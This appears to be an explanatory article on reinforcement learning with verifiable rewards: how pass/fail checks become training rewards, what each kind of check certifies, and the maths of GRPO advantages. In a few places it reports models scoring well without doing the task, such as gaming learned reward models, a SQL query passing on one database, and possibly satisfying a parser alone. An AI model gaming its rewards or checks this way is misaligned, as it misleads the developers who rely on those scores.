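# Pass/fail validation as a reward for training generators of code and structured output

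## How a validation check becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Since about 2024, developers of large language models have relied on it heavily for tasks where a program can check whether the output is right. For example, a model writes a function, a test suite runs it, and the test result is the score. Someone still has to write the tests, but they don't have to supply a reference answer or grade each attempt by hand.

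The *generator* is the language model in training. It produces *artifacts*, complete outputs that a program can examine, such as a function, a database query, a configuration file or a proof in a formal language. A *check* is anything that examines an artifact and returns a *verdict* of pass or fail. Test suites, compilers, proof checkers and schema validators are all checks. A schema validator compares data with a description of the fields and types it must have. Many checks also return *feedback*, text such as an error message or the name of a failed test.

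### Rejecting, retrying and rewarding

The oldest use of a validation check is to reject output. Software teams run a check before a merge or deployment and block any artifact that fails. Blocking an artifact doesn't change the generator, so it will fail just as often when given the same task again.

A check can also trigger a retry. The software around the generator adds the failed artifact and the feedback to the prompt and requests another version. The generator's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, still do not change, so the improvement lasts only as long as the added text stays in the prompt.

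A training program converts the check's pass/fail result into a number, called the *reward*, and uses it to adjust the generator's weights so that the generator produces passing output more often on the first try. The improvement carries over to later tasks even without a check at run time, although a cautious team would keep one.

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, gave these ideas a formal version. Thompson's term for a check that gates a step of a workflow is a *guard*, defined as a function:

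G : A × C → {⊥, ⊤} × Σ*

A is the set of possible artifacts, C is the set of contexts, ⊥ and ⊤ stand for fail and pass, and Σ* is the set of all text strings. A guard takes an artifact and its context (the specification, earlier artifacts, and the record of previous failures) and returns a verdict and feedback. If the artifact passes, the workflow clears the record of failures and moves to the next step. If it fails, the workflow stays at the same step and adds the artifact and its feedback to the context, and the generator tries again until it reaches a retry limit. In one of Thompson's traces, the task was to implement a stack, a simple data structure. The first version crashed when a test removed an item from an empty stack, the guard returned the error message, and the second version handled the empty case and passed.

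Thompson measured this retry loop on 13 open models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. The three Python tasks were a cache that discards its least recently used item, a small template engine, and a password validator whose rules involve arithmetic. Each model had 50 trials per task with a single attempt and 50 more with up to three retries. The largest gain was 66 percentage points, and for models that could do the tasks at all, the loop used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation as a single attempt.

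Part of that gain comes from having more tries. The last column below gives the calculated success rate for four independent attempts if each succeeded as often as the single attempt did.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Up to three retries | Four unrelated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder (9B) | Template engine | 56% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | Cache | 48% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | Template engine | 8% | 42% | 28% |
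| StarCoder2 (15B) | Password validator | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) | Cache | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repetition alone accounts for nearly all of the result in the first two rows. StarCoder2 had no success in 50 single attempts and would not have reached 66% by luck, so the error messages must have helped. They did not help the smallest DeepSeek model. Retries help only if an attempt has some chance of passing. Thompson's reliability argument assumes that this chance is at least ε > 0 for every attempt, so the chance that R attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^R.

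None of these experiments trained a model. The reward appears only in Thompson's section on future research, where a pass earns +1 and a fail earns −1. Thompson calls this signal "trustworthy, albeit sparse" and suggests that training on it could in theory reduce the loop's cost from 2.1 times that of a single attempt toward 1.0. Thompson also argues that checking after every step would make it easier to tell which action earned the reward. The retry results show that feedback in a prompt can help some models, but they don't show whether training on the verdicts works.

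Other researchers have trained generators with this kind of reward. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write JSON, using a reward that combined a schema validator's results with scores from a learned reward model. *CodeMidas* (2026) trained a coding agent on the results of automatically written tests, without a learned scorer.

### Guards and guard models

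The word "guard" has another meaning in AI safety. LlamaGuard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, which *GLiGuard* (2026) lists as *guard models*, are language models that classify a user's request or a chatbot's reply as harmful or harmless. A guard model estimates the probability of the label "unsafe" given the text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that such systems can be overconfident and can lose accuracy under deliberate attack or on unfamiliar kinds of input.

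Thompson's guards are mostly ordinary programs, though one in the catalog pauses the workflow and asks a person. The same artifact in the same context always gets the same verdict, and an engineer can read the rule that produced it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the deterministic rewards given by compilers and tests, which depend on no model, from learned evaluators, which may drift as models change. A deterministic check can still be inaccurate, because a test suite that misses a bug will pass the same faulty program every time.

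### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a function that converts a duration such as "1h30m" into seconds. The check is a suite of 20 tests, including one that checks that "1h30m" returns 5,400 and another that checks that an empty string produces an error. A generated function passes only if it passes all 20 tests.

The training program first samples eight *attempts* from the generator, all from the same prompt. An attempt, often called a "rollout" in research papers, is one artifact plus any reasoning the generator wrote before it. The generator picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the eight functions differ. The eight attempts together form a *group*.

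Next, the program extracts the code from each attempt and runs the tests. Suppose the third and seventh attempts pass all 20 tests and the other six fail. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the group's rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. One of the failed attempts passes 19 tests and fails only on the empty string, while another is not valid Python, but both get 0.

Training then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which is 2/8, or 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it. After some rescaling, this difference is the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an attempt. Thompson's rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages after rescaling, because the advantage depends on how an attempt did relative to the others in its group.

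Finally, the program changes the weights slightly, making the tokens of the two passing attempts more likely in their contexts and the tokens of the six failing attempts less likely. It then moves on to other tasks. If the duration task comes up again, the changed generator produces eight new attempts, and perhaps three of them pass.

The training step does not use the error messages. If a failing attempt returned 90 where the test expected 5,400, a retry loop could put that fact in the next prompt, but the training step uses only the reward of 0. It also needs no correct solution to copy, unlike supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The generator has to find the passing functions itself, and training makes them more common.

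Real training runs repeat the step on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The reward for programming problems came from running the code against prepared test cases, and the reward for math came from comparing the final answer with a known one. Responses in the right format earned a further reward. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the model's average success on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models in large training runs found ways to score well with them without doing better work.

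### Two meanings of "sparse"

Researchers call a reward sparse for at least two reasons. One is that it comes only once, at the end of an attempt. The duration task's reward is sparse in this sense because the tests run only on the finished function, and it would still be sparse if the generator passed nine times out of ten. It makes sense to keep the term *sparse reward* for this meaning.

The other reason is that hardly any attempts receive a positive reward. How many do depends on the *success probability*, p, the chance that one attempt by the current generator passes the check on a given task. Two passes in eight suggest a p of around 0.25, at which about 10% of groups of eight would contain no pass. If p were one in a thousand, more than 99% of groups would contain no pass. Every attempt in those groups would have a reward equal to the group average, so training would not make any of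 them more or less likely. Rewards can also be rare without being delayed. A proof checker that examined each line as the generator wrote it would return results promptly, but a generator that could not write a valid first line would still never receive a positive reward.

This distinction is established in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards and sparse rewards as separate problems. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) studied both in a mathematical model of an agent that learns to pursue a moving target. In that paper, "temporal" sparsity means that the reward comes only at the end of an episode, and "spatial" sparsity means that only a small part of the space of possible outcomes earns a reward. When both were present, spatial sparsity was the main bottleneck.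 Pursuing a target is very different from writing code, so the result is only suggestive for language models, but it fits the arithmetic above, since a late reward can still distinguish good attempts from bad ones, which is impossible if no attempt earns a reward. Thompson uses "sparse" differently, for a reward that can take only two values.

### The name and its spread

This kind of training is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The name comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI. Chat models at the time were commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer. Lambert and colleagues replaced that model with a program that gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.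 They used about 30,000 prompts, all math problems or instructions with checkable constraints, and left code for later work. The gains were modest. On a set of grade-school math problems, their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. "Verifiable" fits code better because many different programs can be correct, and tests can check them without a reference solution. The idea is older than the name; CodeRL, a system from 2022, trained a code generator on unit-test results with the help of a learned critic.

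The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1, made the approach popular. In *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi wrote that RLVR "now underpins most open reasoning models". For coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team reported in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that developers widely regard test results as the most reliable reward. The team's pipeline takes bug fixes from GitHub, restores each project to its state before the fix, and rewards the generator if its own repair makes the tests pass.

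The leading closed labs publish less about their training, but Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks with automatic graders. Several put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. Math and code came first, and demand was growing quickly for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets, where the grader might compare a finished pivot table with a reference copy.

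## What a pass certifies for different kinds of output

Training a generator on a pass/fail check makes it produce more outputs that pass, whether or not they do the task, so the value of the training depends on what a pass guarantees. That can range from some text being valid JSON to a program meeting a formal specification for every possible input.

### Parsing and schema validation

A pass from a parser guarantees only that the text follows the grammar of its format. The duration function from the earlier example could return 0 for every input and still parse.

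A schema validator also checks that the output has the right fields and types. Suppose a café's ordering system requires a drink from the menu and a whole number for the quantity, and a customer asks for two teas. The object {"drink": "coffee", "quantity": 1} gets both the drink and the quantity wrong, but it passes because coffee is on the menu and 1 is a whole number.

Output that fits its schema often contains wrong values. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models as ordering agents, with a setting that forces the output to fit the schema. Every object from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was valid, but only 2% were correct. The strongest model tested, GPT-OSS 120B-fast, also produced only valid objects, and 81.3% were correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) had models extract data from documents and recordings. Nearly all of them could write valid JSON, but the best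 model's values were correct only 83.0% of the time for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

Reinforcement learning can raise schema validity considerably. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* used about 37,000 training schemas, many of them long and deeply nested. The generator could write almost any object that fit the schema, though some tasks fixed the content of one field. With a validator that gave credit for partly valid output, the share of valid output from LLaMA-3.1 8B rose from 36.45% to 79.67%, compared with 60.59% after supervised fine-tuning. In a shorter experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, a plain pass/fail reward raised validity only from 28.51% to 31.15%, while partial credit raised it to 35.59%. Having the generator write comments about the structure as it went helped more than either, raising validity to 44.89%.

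Some older JSON tests are now too easy to be very informative. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B already scored 88–96% on them and nearly 100% after reinforcement learning. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked sequence and fills in tokens at many positions, while most language models write from left to right. On a harder set of schemas, reinforcement learning raised the share of its outputs that were valid from 60.55% to 69.44%, and a more precise way of assigning credit to tokens raised it to 81.10%.

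Higher validity does not necessarily bring better content. *SO-Bench* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to extract structured data from images. The reward depended on how many fields matched the correct answer, with a small penalty for breaking the schema. Schema validity improved significantly, but field accuracy improved only slightly. *SO-Bench* suggests this was because the small model had little to learn from its own attempts.

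### Types and static analysis

A type checker confirms that each operation in a program receives the kind of value it accepts. Other static analyzers, which also examine code without running it, check for problems such as undefined names and unreachable lines. Suppose the duration function multiplies both the hours and the minutes by 60, so it returns 1,860 for "1h30m" instead of 5,400. It would still pass these checks, because it takes text and returns a whole number, and every name in it is defined.

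Similar checks exist for infrastructure configurations, which are files that describe the servers, networks and permissions a company wants from a cloud provider. According to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), a correct configuration for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool, needs valid syntax, fields that match the provider's current schema, consistent references between resources, and compliance with the organization's policies. A configuration that puts a database in Frankfurt when the task specified Dublin can meet all of these requirements unless a policy restricts the location. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) discusses further checks on cost and on whether the configuration deploys in a sandbox, which the Frankfurt configuration could also pass.

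*IaC-Guard-V* (2026) describes TerraFormer, a Terraform generator trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a verifier's results. The 14-billion-parameter model outperformed models 50 times larger on correctness and security compliance. Its verifier scores compliance with policies but does not check for regressions, so an edit could satisfy every policy and still break something that worked before.

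### Running the output

Code that passes its tests gives the right results on the tested inputs. A function that parses durations may pass all 20 of its tests and still fail on "2d" if none of them includes days.

Researchers who train models to write SQL, the standard language for database queries, usually run the generated query and a reference query on the same database and compare the results. *Reward Blindness* (2026) writes this reward as:

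R(q) = 1 if O(q, D) = O(q*, D), and 0 otherwise

A generated query q passes if its output on database D, O(q, D), matches the reference query's output, O(q*, D). A pass guarantees the right answer on D, but q may give a wrong answer once the data change.

In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) asked their model how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, and its query counted distinct orders instead. Each buyer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query passed. On another version of the data, where two customers had placed five orders between them, the correct answer was 12 and the query returned 15.

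To catch such errors, Rai and colleagues ran each query on two or three altered copies of the database that the generator never saw. They then tested whether this check made a better training reward for Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, 9.4% of the model's queries were right on the original test database and four variants. One reward gave 1 for a match on the original database. The other also required that match, but its size depended on the share of hidden copies on which the query was right.

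Over three training runs per reward, the model averaged 11.7% with the single-database reward and 8.4% with the stricter check on hidden copies. The effect of the stricter check varied widely between runs, at −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 percentage points. On Spider, a public set of SQL questions, the model trained with the stricter check scored higher, at 29.3% against 27.8%. The stricter check probably showed no clear benefit because it can change training only where it gives a different reward, and the two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of attempts.

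### Simulators and planners

Hardware designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog and test them in a simulator before manufacture. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation as a training reward. Its check feeds the same random inputs to the generated circuit and a reference circuit and compares the outputs. A circuit without memory gets 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. One with memory also needs clock and reset signals, and the check tries different reset patterns. The reward is 1 if every output matches and the response has the right format, and 0 otherwise.

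Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which solved 32.2% of the RTLLM v1.1 hardware problems on a single attempt. Supervised fine-tuning on 87,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 57.4%. Reinforcement learning on about 3,100 problems then raised it to 72.9%, above DeepSeek-R1's 64.8%. On the easier VerilogEval-Machine problems, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 76.2% to 76.5%.

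Random simulation can miss rare cases. For example, if a circuit should output 1 only when its 32-bit input is zero, a faulty version that always outputs 0 is wrong for one input in about 4.3 billion. A check that draws 100,000 inputs uniformly at random has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of finding the fault.

A simulation can also end without a verdict. During the development of *iCoder-27B* (2026), one test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the generated circuit. The developers decided to give a reward of 1 only for explicit confirmation of correct behavior. A circuit that failed its test got 0, and a separate value of −1 marked attempts that still had no verdict after a retry.

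A program can also simulate plans. A delivery plan might consist of loading a package, driving a truck and unloading. Researchers describe the possible actions and their preconditions in a language called PDDL. A validator called VAL then executes the plan step by step, as *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains, and passes it if every action is possible and the final state matches the goal. The result shows whether the plan solves the problem as described in PDDL. If that description leaves out fuel, though, a plan that drives the truck on an empty tank will pass.

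In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used VAL to train Qwen-3-1.7B on ten planning domains, such as parking cars and operating a ferry. A valid plan that reached the goal earned +1, and failed plans earned between −0.1 and +0.1 depending on the failure. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) of supervised fine-tuning, 51.9% of the model's plans were valid. Half an epoch of reinforcement learning raised this to 80.1%, but three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on a more conventional plan format reached 82.9%. On two domains absent from training, every version of the model scored 0%.

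The guarantee is weaker if the generator also writes the problem. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the generator translates a written description into PDDL, and a planning program has 60 seconds to solve the result. If the description asks for a package to be delivered, a translation that places the package at its destination from the start would be easy to solve, so it would pass this check despite misrepresenting the task.

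### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof. A pass guarantees that the theorem follows from the system's axioms, assuming the checker is sound. Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

Even when a proof is valid, the theorem may not express what someone wanted. Suppose a generator must write a sorting function and prove that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet this requirement. A better specification would also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. The same problem can arise with program verifiers such as Dafny, which check ordinary code against formal specifications.

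Hardware has a comparable method, formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits behave identically for all inputs. It would catch the faulty zero detector. *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that equivalence checking needs a trusted reference design and takes more computation than simulation. *EARL* (2025) still used it in a training reward, after less demanding checks that the circuit compiled and had the right inputs and outputs.

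### Composite checks

Developers often combine several checks and require an artifact to pass all of them. The Verilog reward, for instance, required both the right format and matching outputs. Each added requirement makes a pass more informative and usually rarer. If an artifact has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. With 20 such checks, the chance falls to about 1%, and roughly nine in ten groups of eight attempts would contain no pass.

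Real checks are rarely independent. Code that does not parse also fails every test, so failures tend to overlap and the combined pass rate is higher than the product of the individual pass rates. It can never exceed the lowest of those rates. If no artifact fails more than one check, five checks with 80% pass rates could leave nothing that passes all five.

A composite check can also determine whether an output receives a more detailed score. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs that choose a valuable set of items subject to size limits, prerequisites and conflicts. Formatting accounted for 10% of the reward and various checks on the code for 20%. The remaining 70% depended on the value of the chosen items, but fell to zero if the choice broke any constraint.

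After 90 training steps, the generated programs satisfied every constraint on 97.8% of test problems, and their valid solutions were worth on average 5.0% less than the best found by any tested method. Even when Massoudi and colleagues took the best of 64 programs for each problem, the original model satisfied the constraints on 85.6% of problems, and its solutions fell short of the best by 28.7%. Replacing the strict cutoff with a softer one did not work. The strict version still gave the smaller rewards for format and code, so attempts that broke a constraint did not all receive the same score.

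Masud and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Posterior-GRPO, where a learned score for reasoning quality counts only if the code passes its tests, so good-looking reasoning can't make up for a wrong program.

### Five rewards compared

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in their models and tasks as well as their checks. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried five rewards on the same training problems, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder generate code from left to right, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models.

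The format reward required only that a program could extract some code from the response, and the syntax reward required that the code parse. The similarity reward compared the code with a reference solution. The static-checking reward was the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style in Python. The execution reward was the share of tests passed, so it gave partial credit and was not strictly pass/fail.

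Each model trained on 1,438 hard problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each attempt against the others in its group, as in the duration example. The table shows the share of HumanEval's 164 short Python tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Before | Format | Syntax | Similarity | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
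| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.689 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

Training with the execution reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 0.884 to 0.915, the best result in the table but a gain of only five problems. On LiveCodeBench, a harder and more recent set, the same training lowered the model's score slightly, from 0.297 to 0.291. The HumanEval gain may not be specific to the execution reward. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the experiment with easier training problems, the format and syntax rewards each brought Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.915 on HumanEval, while the execution reward brought it to 0.902.

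The largest change was DiffuCoder's drop on HumanEval from 0.652 to 0.494, a loss of 26 problems, after training with the syntax reward alone. It also got worse on the other four benchmarks. Its HumanEval score fell with the easy and medium training problems too, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to satisfy the parser without solving the task, but does not test this.

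Ouyang and colleagues found that static checking scored higher than execution in ten of the fifteen comparisons across those three models and five benchmarks, and lower in four, with one tie. Several of the differences were below one percentage point, and each configuration had only one random seed. This evidence is more mixed than their conclusion that static checking is a strong alternative to execution, and better for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder. In the SQL experiment, changing the seed reversed which reward did better, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

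Summing the rewards did not reliably help. With all five rewards, Qwen2.5-Coder reached 0.909 on HumanEval, just below its result with execution alone. DiffuCoder fell to 0.476 with format and execution combined, and to 0.585 with all five. A sum of rewards is much more lenient than a composite check, because an attempt can receive the format reward even if it fails every test.

Introducing the four rewards in stages worked better than using them all at once. Training began with format, then moved on to syntax, static checking and execution, advancing when the model's recent average on the current reward passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder scored 0.646, compared with 0.573 when it trained on all four together. That recovered most of the loss but was still slightly below the score before training. For Qwen2.5-Coder, staging raised the score from 0.872 to 0.902.

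### The cost of running checks

Stronger checks usually take longer to run, and training may need millions of checks. In the Ouyang experiments, execution roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models compared with the format and syntax rewards, while static checking added little. For the diffusion models, training time hardly depended on the reward because generating the attempts was already slow.

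The computing time required varies greatly with the type of artifact. Rai and colleagues used small additional SQL databases, and running the hidden copies added about a millisecond of processor time per attempt. Belcamino and colleagues found that an epoch of reinforcement learning for their planning model took about five times as long as supervised training, because the generator had to produce several plans for each problem and VAL had to check them all. In the Verilog project, supervised fine-tuning took 624 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 2,032, although reinforcement learning used far fewer problems.

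Masud and colleagues distinguish between tasks such as writing a single function, where tests take little compute, and fixing bugs in a large repository, where each test run takes a lot. Some systems for repository work don't run tests during training and instead reward similarity to a known fix, which may penalize a correct fix that looks different.

Pass/fail validation also requires tests, and Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) note in *Aletheia* that programs that run on their own and come with good tests are scarce, and that writing tests by hand does not scale. They studied language models that judge code without running it. They trained these models on 50,000 lists of two to five programs. In each list, exactly one program had passed every test, and they rewarded the model for picking it. Such a model could replace test runs when training a generator, but its verdict is only a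 prediction. According to the paper, edits that changed a program's text but not its behavior could mislead earlier models of this kind.

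## How a pass or a fail changes the generator's weights

Gradient-based training changes each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect a score. A verdict is awkward to use as the score because it doesn't change gradually with the weights. A function that fails one of its 20 tests will still fail after any adjustment to the generator. The success probability p does change gradually, because the weights determine how likely the generator is to write each possible function. Training on verdicts therefore estimates the gradient of p, which is the list of rates at which p would change as each weight increased, and moves the weights in that direction.

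### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator produces attempt y for a given task, and let r(y) be 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The success probability is the total probability of all the passing attempts:

p = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum runs over every possible attempt, which is far too many to list. The verdict on a given attempt doesn't depend on the weights, so only π(y) changes when the weights do, and the gradient of p, written ∇p, is

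∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

A rule from calculus, ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), turns this into

∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Each term now contains π(y), the probability that the generator produces y. The sum is therefore an average over the generator's own attempts, and a training program can estimate it by sampling a few attempts, running the check on each, and averaging r(y) ∇log π(y). The program needs only the verdicts, so the check's inner workings don't matter. This method is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. Davis and Recht (2025) derive it this way for language models in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

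The term ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes attempt y more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same term to make an example answer more likely. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) presents REINFORCE as fine-tuning on the model's own samples, with each sample weighted by how good it was.

The formula can be checked on a generator that has one weight, w, and can write only two functions, one that passes and one that fails. It writes the passing function with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is currently 0.25. Then ∇log π is 0.75 for the passing function and −0.25 for the failing one. The average of r(y) ∇log π(y) is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0 × (−0.25) = 0.1875, which equals the slope of p with respect to w at that point.

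### Subtracting the average reward

With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE makes passing attempts more likely and ignores failing ones. Most training programs first subtract a *baseline*, b, from every reward. This doesn't change the average result, because the baseline contributes

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = 0

The probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

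The baseline makes the estimate less noisy. In the two-function example, an estimate from a single attempt is 0.75 after a pass and 0 after a fail. With a baseline of 0.25, it is 0.5625 after a pass and 0.0625 after a fail. Both versions average 0.1875, but the baseline reduces the variance from about 0.105 to 0.047.

A common choice for b is the group's average reward. Because that average includes the attempt being scored, the expected gradient shrinks slightly, to 7/8 of its full size in a group of eight. The RLOO method corrects for this by comparing each attempt with the average of the others. According to *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), RLOO and GRPO move the weights in the same direction for any one task, but by different amounts.

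### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

With two passes in eight, as in the duration example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each fail gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages depend only on how many attempts passed:

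| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts get the same verdict, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) showed that otherwise a pass gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)), where in practice p is the share of the group that passed. The rarer verdict always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value, so training mostly reinforces the few passes on a hard task and mostly discourages the few failures on an easy one.

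Some programs compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, as *SPPO* (2026) does in its derivation. With two passes in eight, this gives about +1.62 for each pass and −0.54 for each fail, so published numbers can differ slightly for the same group.

GRPO applies an attempt's advantage equally to all of its tokens. It also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, which is called *clipping*. Rescaling the advantages is useful because very large ones can make updates too aggressive and tiny ones can make updates vanish, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

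### Rewards of +1 and −1

Thompson's reward of +1 or −1 equals 2r − 1, where r is the 1/0 reward. Subtracting 1 from every attempt's reward acts like a baseline and doesn't change the gradient on average. The expected gradient is therefore 2∇p, and a developer could get the same average update from the 1/0 reward by doubling the learning rate, which scales each update.

GRPO computes the same advantages from +1/−1 rewards as from 1/0 rewards. With two passes in eight, the +1/−1 rewards average −0.5, so a pass is 1.5 above the average and a fail is 0.5 below it. These differences are twice as large as with 1/0 rewards, but so is the standard deviation, at 0.866. Dividing by it gives the same advantages, +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail.

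Without a baseline, the 1/0 and +1/−1 rewards have very different effects on a group in which all eight attempts fail. The 1/0 reward leaves the weights unchanged, while +1/−1 makes all eight attempts less likely. That may not help, because the probability moves to other outputs and the group contains no information about which of them are better. If all eight pass, both rewards make all eight more likely.

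*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines how training on passing and failing attempts shifts probability among tokens. When training makes a token from a passing attempt more likely, every other token at that position becomes less likely, including tokens that would have led to other correct answers. When training makes a token from a failing attempt less likely, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. This change is small if the generator was nearly certain of the token, as with routine grammar.

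They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, sampling eight attempts per problem. They tried updating the weights on only the passes and, separately, on only the failures. The table shows *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for two sets of test problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
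| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Passes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training on failures alone did almost as well as GRPO on a single attempt, and it kept the model's ability to find a correct answer at least once in 256 attempts. Training on passes alone reduced that ability. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are only a few problems out of 30, but the MATH results show the same pattern.

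Rewarding only passes (1/0) and penalizing only failures (0/−1) have the same expected gradient, so any difference in their results must come from things the average leaves out, such as the small number of attempts and the several updates made from each batch. Eight attempts can contain only a few of the correct solutions to a problem, and reinforcing those few takes probability from all the correct solutions that didn't come up. Zhu and colleagues got a good compromise by keeping both kinds of update and giving passes a tenth of their usual weight. Their model then solved 76.6% of MATH problems with one attempt and 96.7% with 256.

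Later work supports the result for passes more than the result for failures. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training on passes alone also made outputs less varied very quickly. But training on failures alone only matched a GRPO variant at 32 attempts on a Qwen math model, and training on either alone damaged reasoning. Negative rewards are also risky when the attempts come from an older version of the generator. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) found that plain REINFORCE degraded substantially in that case.

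### When the scale of the reward matters

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the total reward but not the relative sizes of its parts. Suppose the developer of the duration function adds a bonus of 1 for including a usage comment. One attempt passes the tests without a comment, and another fails them but has a comment. With a 1/0 test reward, both attempts total 1 and get the same advantage. With +1/−1, the totals are 1 and 0, so the working function gets the higher advantage.

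When several rewards are combined, the one with the largest spread can outweigh the rest. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the variance that determines GRPO's denominator.

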